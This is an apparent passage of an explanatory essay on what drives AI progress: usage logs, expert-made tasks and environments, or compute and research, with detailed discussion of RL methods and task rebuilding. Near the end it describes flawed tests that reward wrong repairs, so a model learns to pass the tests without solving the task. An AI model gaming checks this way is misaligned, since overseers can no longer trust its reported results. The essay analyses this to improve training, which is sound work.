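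Estimates of total spending vary widely. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. *Feeding the machine*, a magazine feature from December 2025, gives a rough industry estimate of over $10 billion for all training data that year, most of it from about five companies. DePue puts payments to outside suppliers at about $7 billion a year and expects the total to pass $100 billion by 2030. Xu reports that the leading labs' combined budgets for environments alone would be well over $10 billion in 2026. The estimates cover different things, and none comes from the companies' published accounts.

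Even the highest current figure is small compared with spending on compute. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

### What the experts supply

Experts contribute to training in several ways. A bookkeeper might record a demonstration of how to trace the doubled discounts, which the developer can use for supervised fine-tuning. The bookkeeper might also critique an agent's attempt, pointing out that the agent counted a cancelled order. Increasingly, developers want rubrics, which are lists of criteria for scoring work that has no single right answer. In Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, the head of the expert-hiring company Mercor discusses why AI labs need rubrics more than raw text.

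Suppose the shop's agent must also write a memo to the owner. A rubric could give four points for naming the cause, four for the correct loss and two for the number of orders. It could also take away five for suggesting that the shop bill its customers for the difference. The penalty reflects most of the bookkeeper's judgment. A model can apply the rubric to thousands of memos, so an hour of expert time produces many more graded memos than it would if the expert graded each one.

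Foody (2025), in *The Economy will Become an RL Environment Machine*, describes a project in which 100 people looked for mistakes by a leading agent as it used a software tool, and wrote rubrics to score them. At first everyone could find mistakes easily, but six months later only 20 people could. All 100 could contribute again once the agent had more tools and tasks that would take a person over ten hours. The agent clearly improved, but Foody does not separate the effect of the rubrics from that of any other changes its developer made in those six months. As Mercor's chief executive, Foody also has an interest in showing that demand for experts will last.

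The industry is large. Kan and colleagues report that Mercor, Surge and Handshake each have annualised revenue of at least $1 billion, and that experts logged 2,517,000 hours on Mercor's platform in the second quarter of 2026. That equals about 4,800 people working full time. Most experts seem to work far less than full time, since around 30,000 professionals are on the platform each week, according to a feature excerpted by beSpacific. At Mercor's recent average of over $100 an hour, that quarter's work would cost more than $250 million.

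Finding experts is easier than supervising them. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees worried about contractors who secretly have a language model do the work. A developer paying for a bookkeeper's judgment would then get another model's output instead.

### Recorded work and purchased files

Experts who invent tasks from scratch tend to produce artificial ones. Kan and colleagues explain that people under pressure to write tasks that a leading model fails make them harder but less realistic. They criticise GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional tasks, for including a prompt of over 1,000 words that asks for an itinerary. In real life, most of the difficulty would lie in finding the details in emails and text messages, and anyone who had already written them down could have made the itinerary in less time than it took to write the prompt.

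Developers want recordings of people doing their ordinary jobs. Meta began collecting them from its own staff in April 2026. Its software captured mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots on employees' computers in the United States, according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*. A Meta spokesperson told LeadDev that agents need real examples of actions such as choosing from a dropdown menu (*Meta is watching workers’ clicks and keystrokes to train AI*, 2026).

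A model can learn to imitate these movements directly, but Kan and colleagues think recordings are more useful for building environments. Suppose a recording shows the shop's bookkeeper tracing the doubled discounts. Engineers can recreate the starting files, turn the bookkeeper's goal into a request, and have the grader check the agent's work against the final state of the accounts. If they have thousands of recordings of similar work, a language model can compare them and draft a rubric. A person then reviews the draft and decides how much each criterion should count. New recordings also keep tasks up to date. Kan and colleagues point out that a good coding task in July 2026 would have the agent direct other agents, which programmers had not been doing seven months earlier.

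In the same article, they described Meta's recordings as some of the most valuable data in the world. In June, Washenko reported in *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* (2026) that Meta had exposed sensitive data from the recording programme to the whole company. By September, Meta had suspended the programme after employee protests and the leak, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026).

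Other developers buy old emails and Slack messages from failed startups to build simulated workplaces, Gizmodo reports. One of these startups, the captioning company cielo24, sold 13 years of messages, emails and task records, according to beSpacific's *AI's New Training Data*. SimpleClosure, which helps companies shut down, handled nearly 100 such sales in a year and recovered over $1 million for the founders (only a little over $10,000 a company), according to Futurism's *Whale Fall*.

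The largest known sale involves Spirit Airlines, which went out of business in 2026. Hong (2026), in *'Adding insult to injury'*, reports that Google won an auction for the airline's internal records with a $10 million bid, ahead of Mercor's $7.5 million. The archive includes about 100 million emails and 500 million chat messages, so Google would pay less than two cents a message. The same money would buy about 2,000 coding tasks at $5,000 each. The low price makes sense because the archive contains no graders and much of it probably concerns routine matters. Google would still have to find the useful problems and build environments around them.

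The airline's staff never agreed to the sale of their data. Google says that a third party will remove personal information before the transfer, but the sale agreement mentions the privacy of consumers and not of employees (Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji, 2026, *Spirit Airlines Is Selling Its Workers’ Data. That Can’t Fly*). In an October letter, 121 members of Congress asked the companies to halt the deal and warned that removing names does not necessarily make records anonymous (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers warn Google could expose Spirit Airlines data*).

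Developers can avoid most of these problems by commissioning recordings from workers, who agree beforehand, usually for pay. Axios' *Verb lets you sell your data to AI labs for training* (2026) describes a consumer version, in which people choose what a phone app collects, set a price and exclude buyers they dislike. Usage logs differ because users of an AI product mostly share their sessions by accepting a setting, and the businesses whose work would be most useful are largely exempt.

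The screen recording is also more complete than a usage log, which begins when someone asks the agent for help and contains only what passes through the agent. If the bookkeeper had already spent an hour checking bank statements and phoned the owner about cancelled orders, the log would include neither. The recording would capture the checking, but the developer would have to ask about the phone call.

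When a developer assigns the task, it can set a known goal, save the files before the worker starts and have the worker explain any odd decisions. Recordings of an ordinary working day, like Meta's, are more natural, but the developer has to guess where one task ends and the next begins. Usage logs record how the developer's own agent fails at a job and how customers react, which neither kind of recording necessarily shows.

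### Spending as evidence

Developers' spending on experts and environments is better evidence of value than their collection of usage logs, because logs cost almost nothing to keep. A developer can train a model on a sample of tasks, measure the result and decline to buy more if the tasks don't help. Developers keep buying as prices rise, so they probably find that the tasks improve their models. They may also be copying each other, or buying in case a rival is right about the tasks' value.

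Spending cannot establish which kind of data matters more. Developers pay outside suppliers for tasks but don't pay customers for their sessions, so a developer could gain equally from both and appear to depend entirely on the tasks it buys. For example, Kan and colleagues credit Anthropic's strength in coding partly to its heavy purchases of coding tasks, but Anthropic also has a popular coding agent, Claude Code, and trains on the sessions of individual users who allow it.

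Published results would be better evidence for this view than budgets are. Scale AI says that open models trained in its environments improved on the corresponding public benchmarks, but it gives no figures. Even a large gain on those benchmarks would not show whether the skill carries over to work less like the training tasks.

People who build environments also rely on product data to decide what to build. Barber and Denain note that Cursor can turn its users' data into training tasks, and one of their interviewees said a good task builder has to know how people really use the tools. Kourabi and Patel think carefully chosen user data lets Cursor and its rival Windsurf train competitive models without a large lab's resources. They think Google has a similar opportunity, since its product managers can see how hundreds of millions of people use its documents and spreadsheets. DePue emphasizes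 buying data but still expects the data flywheels in consumer products to be "massive".

But choosing tasks takes much less usage data than training on the sessions themselves. A few dozen sessions may be enough to show that the shop's agent keeps counting cancelled orders. A developer with no bookkeeping customers could find the same problem by paying a few bookkeepers to try the agent for a week.

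## The view that compute, research and AI-made data matter more than either

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks compute and research account for most of the progress in AI. On this view, better training methods, the compute to test them and the data that AI models produce matter more than paid bookkeepers or customers' usage logs.

### Greenblatt's estimate

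Greenblatt debated the point with Dwarkesh Patel in August 2026, in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ryan Greenblatt*. He said afterwards that he thinks AI progress would be less than 25% slower if each company limited its spending on expert-made data to about $100 million a year. A year's progress would then take at most 16 months. The limit would cover paying people to make or label individual pieces of data, but not research on how to make data, so a company could still pay its own staff to design better training environments or work out which web pages are worth training on.

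Greenblatt points out that companies spend much less on expert data than on researchers and experiments, and he doesn't think spending on it is growing especially fast. He thinks environments have improved mainly because developers have learned which ones to build and now use AI models to build them. In his view, most labelling takes decent general judgment, not expertise beyond the model's own. He also thinks skills carry over between fields. As far as he can tell, Anthropic does not hire large numbers of mathematicians or cybersecurity experts to label data, yet its models keep improving in both fields.

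The cybersecurity example is doubtful, because DePue attributes Anthropic's lead in that field to focused data collection. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Peter McIntyre also describes a shortage of experts. His company, Trajectory Labs, builds environments for several leading developers and trains models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. That training requires people skilled at such attacks, and McIntyre says the number available to hire is limited.

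In the debate, Patel cited a report that Google was paying close to $2 billion for the environment builder Mechanize. Greenblatt replied that if spending shows what matters, compute must matter much more, because companies spend 10 or 20 times as much on it as on data. Patel answered that oil is only 1.5% of GDP, but the economy would stop without it.

Both could be right, because Patel is describing the loss of all expert data and Greenblatt the loss of most of it. As an illustration, suppose that the pace of progress *P* depends on compute *K* and expert data *H*:

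*P* = *K*ᵃ × *H*ᵇ, with *a* + *b* = 1

A company that divides its budget to make the fastest progress will spend a share *a* on compute and *b* on expert data. If it spends ten times as much on compute as on expert data, *b* is 1/11, or about 0.09, and cutting expert data from $1 billion a year to $100 million would slow progress by 19%. If it spends 20 times as much, the same cut would slow progress by 10%. For the cut to slow progress by Greenblatt's 25%, *b* would have to be about 0.125. With no expert data at all, progress would stop, as Patel says.

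However, budgets reveal *b* only if companies can buy as much of each input as they want. Patel thinks they spend so much on compute partly because it is easier to scale up than data. If good experts are scarce, companies buy less of their work than they want, and the budget understates its value. If *b* were 0.3, the same cut would halve the pace of progress.

Greenblatt expects a small amount of usage data to provide most of the benefit. He guesses that a random sample of the environments used to train Anthropic's Mythos would look very different from the work people give it. He thinks skills that carry over from training and a small amount of data about real use compensate for most of that difference. If he is right, a developer needs some sessions like the one at the online shop but would gain little from having a million of them.

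Greenblatt suggests a comparison that could test part of this. One team would use current methods and have Mythos 5 build the training pipeline, with hardly any help from experts. Another would use the weaker methods of 2024 with a great many experts. He expects the first team to do quite well. But even a clear win for that team would be hard to interpret, because Mythos 5 would probably pass on some of what it had learned from the tasks Anthropic buys and from users' sessions.

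### When better data counts as research

In September 2026, Patel published an experiment on the Dwarkesh Podcast website that measured how much of the improvement in pretraining between 2019 and 2025 came from better data and how much from better models. For each year, the experimenters chose a published recipe for building a model, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and a public text collection. The earliest collection, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. The latest, UltraFineWeb, is a much larger and more carefully filtered collection of web pages.

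They trained small models with different combinations of recipes and data collections, then scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. They expressed each gain as a compute multiplier, meaning how many times more computing power the older version needs to reach the same score. Newer data gave a multiplier of 12.0 and newer recipes gave 3.7. Updating both together gave 1.57 a year, which compounds to about 15 over six years, well below the 44 that multiplying the two separate gains would give.

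The largest runs used 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. GPT-3 (2020) used about 30,000 times as many, and Greenblatt estimates that Mythos used more than a thousand times as many as GPT-3. Data quality might matter less at that scale because, Patel suggests, a large model can absorb poor text that would waste a small model's limited capacity. Much of the research on models also went into making very large training runs possible, and an experiment on tiny models cannot detect that benefit.

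The choice of benchmark also affects the result. The Pile, a collection that includes code, legal opinions and scientific papers, did much worse than OpenWebText, probably because the benchmarks mostly test familiarity with ordinary English web text. A test of coding agents might have ranked the collections differently.

The experiment offers no direct evidence about usage logs, because none of the text collections was a set of agent sessions. Most were different selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The experimenters did not test expert-made data, AI-made data or reinforcement learning, which Patel credits with much of the progress of the past two years.

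The result doesn't settle the argument between Patel and Greenblatt either. A multiplier of 12.0 seems to favour data over research, but Greenblatt counts better filtering as research, because engineers can find a good filter by training models on different selections and comparing the results. They need compute for this, but not customers or material written by experts.

### Compute and what AI can make with it

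Developers also use compute to produce data. According to guesses reported by Transformer, this takes about 20% of AI companies' compute, which would mean billions of dollars a year at each company. If a model writes thousands of variations on the shop's discount bug and keeps those with working tests, the developer's spending counts as compute even though it produces data. The ratio of 10 or 20 to one therefore understates how much developers invest in data of all kinds. Producing data this way works best in coding and mathematics, where checking an answer is easier than finding one.

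Google's recent statements suggest that compute matters a great deal. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), Google DeepMind said in October that its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend on the company's internal capability index because of more compute and organisational investment. This explains only the gain above the trend, and usage data could still have contributed to the trend itself.

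Google also gives up revenue to have more compute for its own models. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said its cloud business always gives up some short-term income to support frontier AI, as Long Yue reports in *谷歌CEO最新访谈*.

AI's own contribution to research is harder to judge. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that AI was automating parts of AI research but had not significantly accelerated it overall. But The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that in November DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. Both statements could be true if AI speeds up some steps of research while others still have to wait for people or chips.

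Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, thinks AI will also make private data less valuable. In a 2025 Sequoia Capital interview, *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, he describes much of this data as "embodied labor", the product of someone calling all the customers or working through all the case studies, which AI can now do cheaply. McGrew recalls that finance companies once hoped to train better models on their private data, but the next generation of GPT beat all of them.

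By this reasoning, a rival without the shop's records could have agents repair thousands of invented bugs in discount code. The argument is weaker for data about how people behave. An agent that calls customers still has to learn from real people, much as Reed says, but a company with no users of its own can pay for those calls.

McGrew placed the data that Cursor gets from programmers and Tesla gets from drivers "in the middle" because there is so much of it, but warned that a model might memorise one user's details and reveal them to another. He is more confident about the value of data that customers trust a company to use on their behalf. His financial adviser, for example, needs to know what he owns to choose his next investment, but knowing it does not make her a better adviser. A usage log that works in the same way would help an agent serve one customer better without making it more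 capable.

### Davidson and Reed on data that does not exist yet

In a September 2026 essay for Forethought, Tom Davidson asks whether a shortage of data would stop AI systems from improving one another very quickly inside a data centre. A developer's data could fall short in quantity, quality or coverage. For the shop, that would mean too few coding tasks, coding tasks that are too easy or badly made, or no bookkeeping tasks.

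Davidson worries least about the quantity of data, because researchers can reuse the same data in many experiments, and better software lets a model learn the same skills from less of it. Quality would become a problem once models surpassed the best human experts. Until then, developers can draw on what people know and have built. After that, models would have to create better examples than any that exist, which takes more thought and more compute. Coverage would suffer because models would not have millions of tutorials and code files to learn newly invented techniques from, as they did for older ones.

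Davidson argues that these problems would slow each step by about the same proportion, so progress could still accelerate. In an example from Forethought's essay, AI takes four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, then one month to reach superintelligence. If a data shortage makes each step take 50% longer, the steps take six months and one and a half months, so the second still takes a quarter as long as the first. The argument depends on the delay staying roughly proportional. If the shortage instead made the second step take six times as long, both steps would take six months and progress would not accelerate.

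AI would still have to learn the rest of the economy's work. Davidson expects it to invent a learning method that needs as few examples as people do, and argues that learning methods transfer between fields much better than trained models. A model trained on chess plays Go badly, but the same learning algorithm, DeepMind's AlphaZero, mastered both games. Language models use the Transformer, a design that engineers developed for text but that also works for images, sound and robots. So a learning method that AI developed on digital tasks could learn bookkeeping, even if the model trained on those tasks could not do it. If 1,000 people in each job recorded their work for four months, the AI would have over 300 years of experience in each job.

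AlphaZero is an awkward example, however, because the rules of Go let a computer simulate the game perfectly. Most work depends on people's reactions, which Reed thinks nobody can simulate. Even the most efficient learning method also needs some data.

Reed told Transformer that missing data would also slow AI research. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work, he suspects that developers would need months of recordings to begin, and that the first attempt would fail. He thinks delays like these could add several years.

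Davidson accepts that AI would need real-world data to learn real-world jobs, and that data shortages might significantly delay the automation of AI research. That concession is more relevant to current agents than the rest of the essay, which is mostly about much more advanced systems.

The case for rapid progress also depends on a learning method that nobody has invented yet. Davidson thinks several approaches are promising, but says it is unclear how much more efficiently language models learn from data than they used to. Davidson suggests checking new methods on a few real tasks, but does not say how many would be enough. This would be difficult for work that takes years to show results, such as running a company.

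Reed does not say how much real use agents would need. If an agent could learn a job from what a new employee sees in three months, a developer could get that experience from a few willing businesses.

Greenblatt thinks agents can also learn much of a job after they start it. He estimates that after about an hour, a model can know a large codebase as well as a person would after a few weeks, though not as well as someone who has worked on it for two years. An agent that learned the shop's code this way would not need the shop's old sessions in its training data.

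Reed also has to explain why models have improved at work that is difficult to practise. Greenblatt says it is hard to find such a field in which they did not improve much between GPT-4 and Mythos. In Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, says that reinforcement learning already produces some general skill, but suggests that if AI has not transformed the world by 2036, the most likely technical reason is a persistent gap between simulation and reality. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Ryan Greenblatt* goes further than Greenblatt and says that asking which skills will have data is "the wrong sub-question", because even current models learn more than their examples show. None of this rules out the simpler explanation that developers bought more data for those fields too.

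### Where the three views disagree

People who emphasise deployment, expert-made data, or compute and research disagree on four questions that public evidence can help answer. Can a log of the programmer's session at the shop replace an environment where a model can attempt the repair repeatedly? What has training on logs achieved so far in chatbots and coding agents? Do agents need real use to learn to handle rare situations, or can developers and their models invent enough of them? Do the companies with the most users have the most capable agents?

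## Whether a logged trace can replace an environment that can be reset

Suppose a developer has a complete log of the programmer's session at the shop, including the request, the agent's attempt to block reloading, the programmer's objection, the server-side repair and the commit. For reinforcement learning (RL), the developer also needs an environment where the model can start again and try something else.

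*Davinci-Tool* (2026), on training data for agents that use tools, defines an environment that can be reset by its five parts:

*W* = (*S*, *T*, *ρ*, *P*, *E*)

*S* is the set of states the environment can be in, and *T* is the set of tools. The operation *ρ* restores a saved state. *P* determines what each tool call does in each state, and *E* is the evidence a grader can inspect afterwards. At the shop, *S* covers every possible version of the code and the order database, and the log is a single path through *S*. *T* includes an editor and a program that runs the tests, and *ρ* puts the doubled discount back after each attempt.

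### What the log leaves out

A log rarely contains the whole starting state. It includes the files the agent opened, but it may lack the rest of the code, the installed software and the database records. Without these, a new model cannot start from the same state.

The log also doesn't include the results of actions the agent didn't take. The programmer's objection shows that blocking reloads was a mistake, but nobody tried a different edit to the server, so the log doesn't show whether one would have worked or would have broken the refund page.

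Logged traces also lack scores. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) note that real workplaces have no automatic way to tell whether an agent's action achieved the user's goal. A programmer's commit is a poor substitute for a score. Baumann and colleagues found that people wrote all the committed code themselves in 25% of sessions, so those commits are weak evidence of the quality of the agent's edits. They also found that agent-written code introduced more security vulnerabilities than human code, so a developer who trains an agent by rewarding every commit will reward some insecure code.

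Finally, the attempt in the log was made by an older model. A newer one might never block reloads but might make some other mistake that training on the log would not correct. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) offers early evidence that this matters. It compares two ways of training a small model on mathematics solutions that reached the right answer. One used solutions the model had produced before this training, and the other used solutions it produced as it improved. The two did about equally well at first, but the model trained on fresh solutions later pulled well ahead on both benchmarks. The old solutions came from an earlier stage of the same model, so they were a much closer match than last year's usage logs would be.

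### Why one attempt is not enough

*DeepSeekMath* also introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), now a common RL method for language models. When the model makes *G* attempts at one task and attempt *i* earns a reward *rᵢ*, GRPO divides the usual difference from the group mean by the standard deviation to get the attempt's advantage:

*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − group mean) / group standard deviation

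When 16 of 64 repairs pass, dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards changes the advantage of each success from +0.75 to +1.73 and that of each failure from −0.25 to −0.58. If only two pass, each success gets +5.57 and each failure −0.18, so the division gives rare successes much more weight. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) omits the division because the advantage of a success would grow without limit as the success rate approached zero.

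A single logged attempt is a group of one. Its reward equals the group mean, so the numerator and the standard deviation are both zero, and the model learns nothing from the attempt, whether or not the repair worked. Copying the trace 64 times would not help, because every copy would have the same reward.

With an environment, a developer can get a signal even from a task that the model almost always fails. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that a group contains both a success and a failure is

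1 − (1 − *p*)ᴳ − *p*ᴳ

At a success rate of 3%, all 64 attempts fail about 14% of the time (0.97⁶⁴) and almost never all succeed, so the group contains both outcomes about 86% of the time. With 16 attempts, it does so only 39% of the time. *DAPO* (2025) describes a refinement of GRPO that discards tasks on which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, and draws new ones until the batch is full.

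Other RL methods can learn from a single scored attempt at each task. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which GRPO simplifies, trains a second model to predict the reward. If that model predicts 0.4 and the repair scores 1, the attempt scored 0.6 more than expected. But the developer still needs a trustworthy score and enough scored attempts to train the second model. If an older agent made the attempt, the developer must also correct for the difference between that agent and the one being trained.

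### Correcting for an older model's behaviour

Suppose the developer has reliable scores for the shop session and thousands of others. The traces are still off-policy, because the model in training did not produce them. The standard correction, importance sampling, gives more weight to traces that the new model would be more likely to produce. If *μ* is the old model, *π* the new one, *aₜ* the agent's action at step *t* and *hₜ* everything that came before it, the weight of a trace with *n* steps is

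*w* = [*π*(*a₁* | *h₁*) / *μ*(*a₁* | *h₁*)] × … × [*π*(*aₙ* | *hₙ*) / *μ*(*aₙ* | *hₙ*)]

If the new model is twice as likely to take one of the steps and equally likely to take all the others, the trace counts double. The programmer's messages and the test results don't appear in the formula because their probabilities, given what came before, are the same whichever model is acting.

Across all the traces that the old model might produce, *w* averages exactly 1, and the correction is right on average. The difficulty is its variance. A few traces may have enormous weights while the rest count for almost nothing. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, measure this with the effective sample size:

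effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

With many old traces, the equivalent number of fresh attempts is roughly the number of traces divided by the average of *w*², called the second moment. Suppose the squared ratio averages 1.05 at each step, a mild disagreement in which a typical ratio differs from 1 by only about 0.22. If the *n* steps are independent, the second moment is 1.05ⁿ, so the developer needs roughly 1.05ⁿ old traces to match one fresh attempt.

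| Steps in the trace | Old traces needed to match one fresh attempt |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 11 |
| 100 | 130 |
| 200 | 17,000 |

Old traces are therefore quite useful for tasks of ten steps but nearly useless for tasks of 200, at least with this exact correction. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) named this problem.

The example assumes that the squared ratio averages 1.05 at every step, whatever happened earlier. If the two models disagree only about whether to look at the server, and agree on everything afterwards, the second moment will grow far more slowly. But 1.05 may be too low, because one step can contain hundreds of tokens, each with its own ratio. The example also assumes that the old model had some chance of taking any action the new one might take, and that the developer knows the old model's probabilities, which don't exist for edits the programmer made by hand.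 Finally, the conversion to a number of fresh attempts assumes that a trace's weight has little to do with what the model can learn from it.

*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* proposes comparing how often the two models reach each situation, which avoids the long product. This comparison is hard to estimate from recorded data, and probably harder for coding agents, since a situation such as a half-finished repair to one shop's software may occur only once.

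Experiments confirm that stale data can ruin training. Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, using attempts up to ten updates old. The effective sample size collapsed, and then accuracy fell sharply. This happened even though they had capped the importance weights at 8, which delayed the collapse longer than any other form of capping or filtering they tried.

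Capping, also called clipping, reduces variance but introduces bias. With a cap of 8, a trace with a weight of 500 counts as 8, so it can no longer dominate the update. But the largest weights belong to traces that the new model is much more likely to produce than the old one was, so capping them makes the training data look more like the old model's behaviour. *VESPO* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar trade-off in other common fixes. One treats each token separately, which only approximates the full correction. Another replaces the product with an average that doesn't account for length, so a long trace can have the same weight as a short one even if their true weights differ enormously.

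Imitation avoids the variance by dropping the weights. The developer chooses the good traces and trains the new model to reproduce them all equally. The bias is as large as it can be, because the model learns to do what the old agent did in those traces, even if the new model has a better approach. This may be acceptable when the traces are excellent or when the new model is weaker than the old agent.

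Better algorithms have made it easier for RL to train on older data. Huang and colleagues' method takes smaller training steps when the effective sample size falls, and it kept training stable with attempts up to 128 updates old. On a long task with tools, using attempts only two updates old, it matched the accuracy of training on fresh attempts in 42 hours instead of 105. Shen and colleagues' method shrinks extreme weights smoothly instead of cutting them off, and it remained stable when they divided each batch of attempts among 64 successive updates.

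These results show that developers can reuse recent attempts, but they are weak evidence that old usage logs can be reused. Each training run produced its own attempts and could always produce more. A log from last year's product may come from a model with different pretraining, and that model is likely to differ from the one being trained by much more than 128 updates. Cursor avoids most of this problem by retraining within hours, which keeps the model in use close to the one in training.

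### Rebuilding the task

A developer who uses the log only to rebuild the task does not need this correction, because the new model makes its own attempts. But the tests and the snapshot of the old code are both harder to get than they seem.

*REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2026) built tasks from employees' sessions with a coding assistant at Meta. The team could not simply go back to an old version of the company's code, because Meta's search services index only recent code, its command-line tools expire after 30 to 365 days, and some of its build system's indexes last only days or weeks. The paper calls this the "time travel" problem. The team instead took the current code and removed the change that the employee had accepted. This stops working once later edits conflict with the removal, so the team has to keep replacing tasks. A small company could save a copy of the files during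 each session, but that would not solve the problem for software that depends on live services.

Jha and colleagues extracted 132 tasks from tens of thousands of code changes, and they say that RL usually needs thousands of tasks. They used only single-request conversations with one assistant, so a broader effort would find more. They also caution that an agent could pass the tests with a narrow fix that ignores what the employee wanted.

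*Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses longer conversations. It derives 242 tasks from 5,851 sessions in the collection by Baumann and colleagues. A language model first groups the conversations and commits that belong to the same piece of work. Agents then build a container with the original code and tools, write a full task description and create tests. New tests were needed because 57.9% of the programmers' final changes touched no test files.

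The tests must first accept the programmer's own solution and reject versions of it that an agent has deliberately broken, each in one respect. Another agent then attempts the task without seeing the solution. If the test results don't match a careful reading of its work, the agent that wrote the tests revises them.

Lu and colleagues examined 30 tasks whose tests had changed in this second round, using a separate model to judge which repairs were correct. The original tests rejected 68% of correct repairs by GPT-5.6 Terra and 81% of those by GPT-5.5. The revised tests rejected 34% and 49%, but they also accepted more incorrect repairs. The share accepted rose from 8% to 24% for Terra and from 12.5% to 30% for GPT-5.5. About a fifth of Terra's repairs that passed the revised tests were wrong, as were about a third of GPT-5.5's.

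Such errors do more damage in training than in a benchmark, especially on hard tasks. Suppose a model solves a task 3% of the time, and the revised tests make errors at the same rates as they did with Terra. The tests would accept correct solutions in about 2% of attempts and incorrect ones in about 24%, so more than nine in ten rewarded attempts would be wrong. The model would mainly learn to pass the tests without solving the task. Logs do not fully explain these errors, however, since Lu and colleagues found that the official tests of SWE-Bench-Pro, a well-known coding benchmark, accepted 40% of Terra's incorrect repairs.

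The rebuilt tasks seem to be about the right difficulty. Lu and colleagues tried 12 combinations of model and agent software, with three attempts at each task. In 22.8% of cases, the three attempts included both successes and failures, which GRPO needs. All three failed in 60.9% of cases, though larger groups of attempts would include occasional successes in some of those.

Developers can also build resettable copies of software without using any logs, as the suppliers of office environments do. *WebHarbor* (2026) describes such copies of real websites. Each attempt starts from the same frozen database. A program checks the outcome, and then a second agent reviews the attempt and can report that the task itself is broken.

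### Simulating the user

A repository snapshot restores the code but doesn't reproduce the programmer's part in the session. In 87.6% of the tasks that Lu and colleagues built, the user gave some of the requirements after the first message. They put everything the user eventually asked for into the task description. At the shop, this would mean telling the new agent from the start that the server must check for an existing discount. This makes the task clear enough to score, but the agent no longer has to work out that requirement or ask about it, and learning to do so may have been the most useful lesson in the session.

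A user simulator can keep that part of the task. In *SWE-Journey* (2026), a simulated user takes turns with a coding agent in the same container. The benchmark has 30 long projects divided into 594 subtasks, and tests check that new features work and old ones still do. Even if the simulated programmer wrongly approves the blocked reload page, the page can still fail the tests. Tests are less useful for matters of taste, such as how much explanation the programmer wants, so the quality of the reward there depends on the quality of the simulator.

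Logs could improve simulators by showing how real users object and what they leave unsaid. The logs would still be incomplete, because a new agent may ask a question that the programmer in the log never had to answer.

### Learning to predict what happens next

Usage logs contain many examples of an action followed by its result. A developer might use them to train a world model, which predicts how an environment will respond. If the model were accurate enough, an agent could practise on the shop's code without anyone having to restore it. Dong and colleagues object that the world model's accuracy limits how good agents trained this way can become. The model would be least reliable for actions that nobody took, because the log doesn't show their results.

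*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) uses prediction differently. A model acted in an environment, and the experimenters recorded each situation, action and result. They removed most of the examples that were too easy and used GRPO to train the model to predict the results. A prediction earned a reward of 1 if its meaning was close enough to that of the real result, and 0 otherwise. This stage used no expert demonstrations and no information about whether the model had completed its tasks.

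They tested the method on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based world, and on τ²-bench, in which an agent handles customer service requests from a simulated user. They used a different small model for each.

| Training | ALFWorld, tasks completed | τ²-bench, tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 13.0% | 31.9% |
| Prediction only | 32.6% | 38.8% |
| RL with task scores only | 81.0% | 38.0% |
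| Prediction, then RL with task scores | 87.9% | 43.7% |

Learning to predict consequences cut the share of invalid tool calls on τ²-bench from 24.9% to 8.8%, while a control that rewarded only correct formatting produced almost no gain. But on ALFWorld, practice with real scores helped far more than prediction alone.

All the data came from the model's own fresh attempts, so the result does not show that logs can replace environments. A developer could try the same training on users' sessions, which contain the same kind of triplet (situation, action, result), but would need to select the data carefully. When the experimenters kept all the easy examples, the ALFWorld score fell to 2.9%, which they attribute to the many invalid actions in that model's attempts. When they trained the model to reproduce the recorded results word for word, it scored 2.8%. Both scores are far below the untrained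 model's.

### Learning without a score

In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) also train agents without scores, but let them try alternatives. At each step of an expert demonstration, the model proposes several other actions, and the experimenters carry them out to see what happens. In one version, the model learns to predict these results and then imitates the expert. In the other, it uses the results to write an explanation of why the expert's action was better, and then learns from both the explanation and the action.

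Both versions beat plain imitation in all eight environments and with all three of the small models tested. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, success on the simulated shopping site WebShop rose from 47.3% to 58.6% with prediction and 58.2% with explanations. On a travel-planning test, it rose from 17.2% to 25.0% with prediction and 32.2% with explanations. On WebShop, the method did better with an eighth of the demonstrations than imitation did with all of them. Zhang and colleagues also trained the models further with GRPO in three environments, and there too they outperformed models that had started with imitation.

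To test the value of trying the alternatives, Zhang and colleagues had the model explain the expert's actions without seeing what other actions would have led to. Training on these explanations reduced success on WebShop from 47.3% to 25.0%. The model had the same demonstrations in both cases, so the gain depended on information that only the environment could supply. Likewise, having a model comment on the shop's log might do more harm than good unless the developer can also run the edits it discusses.

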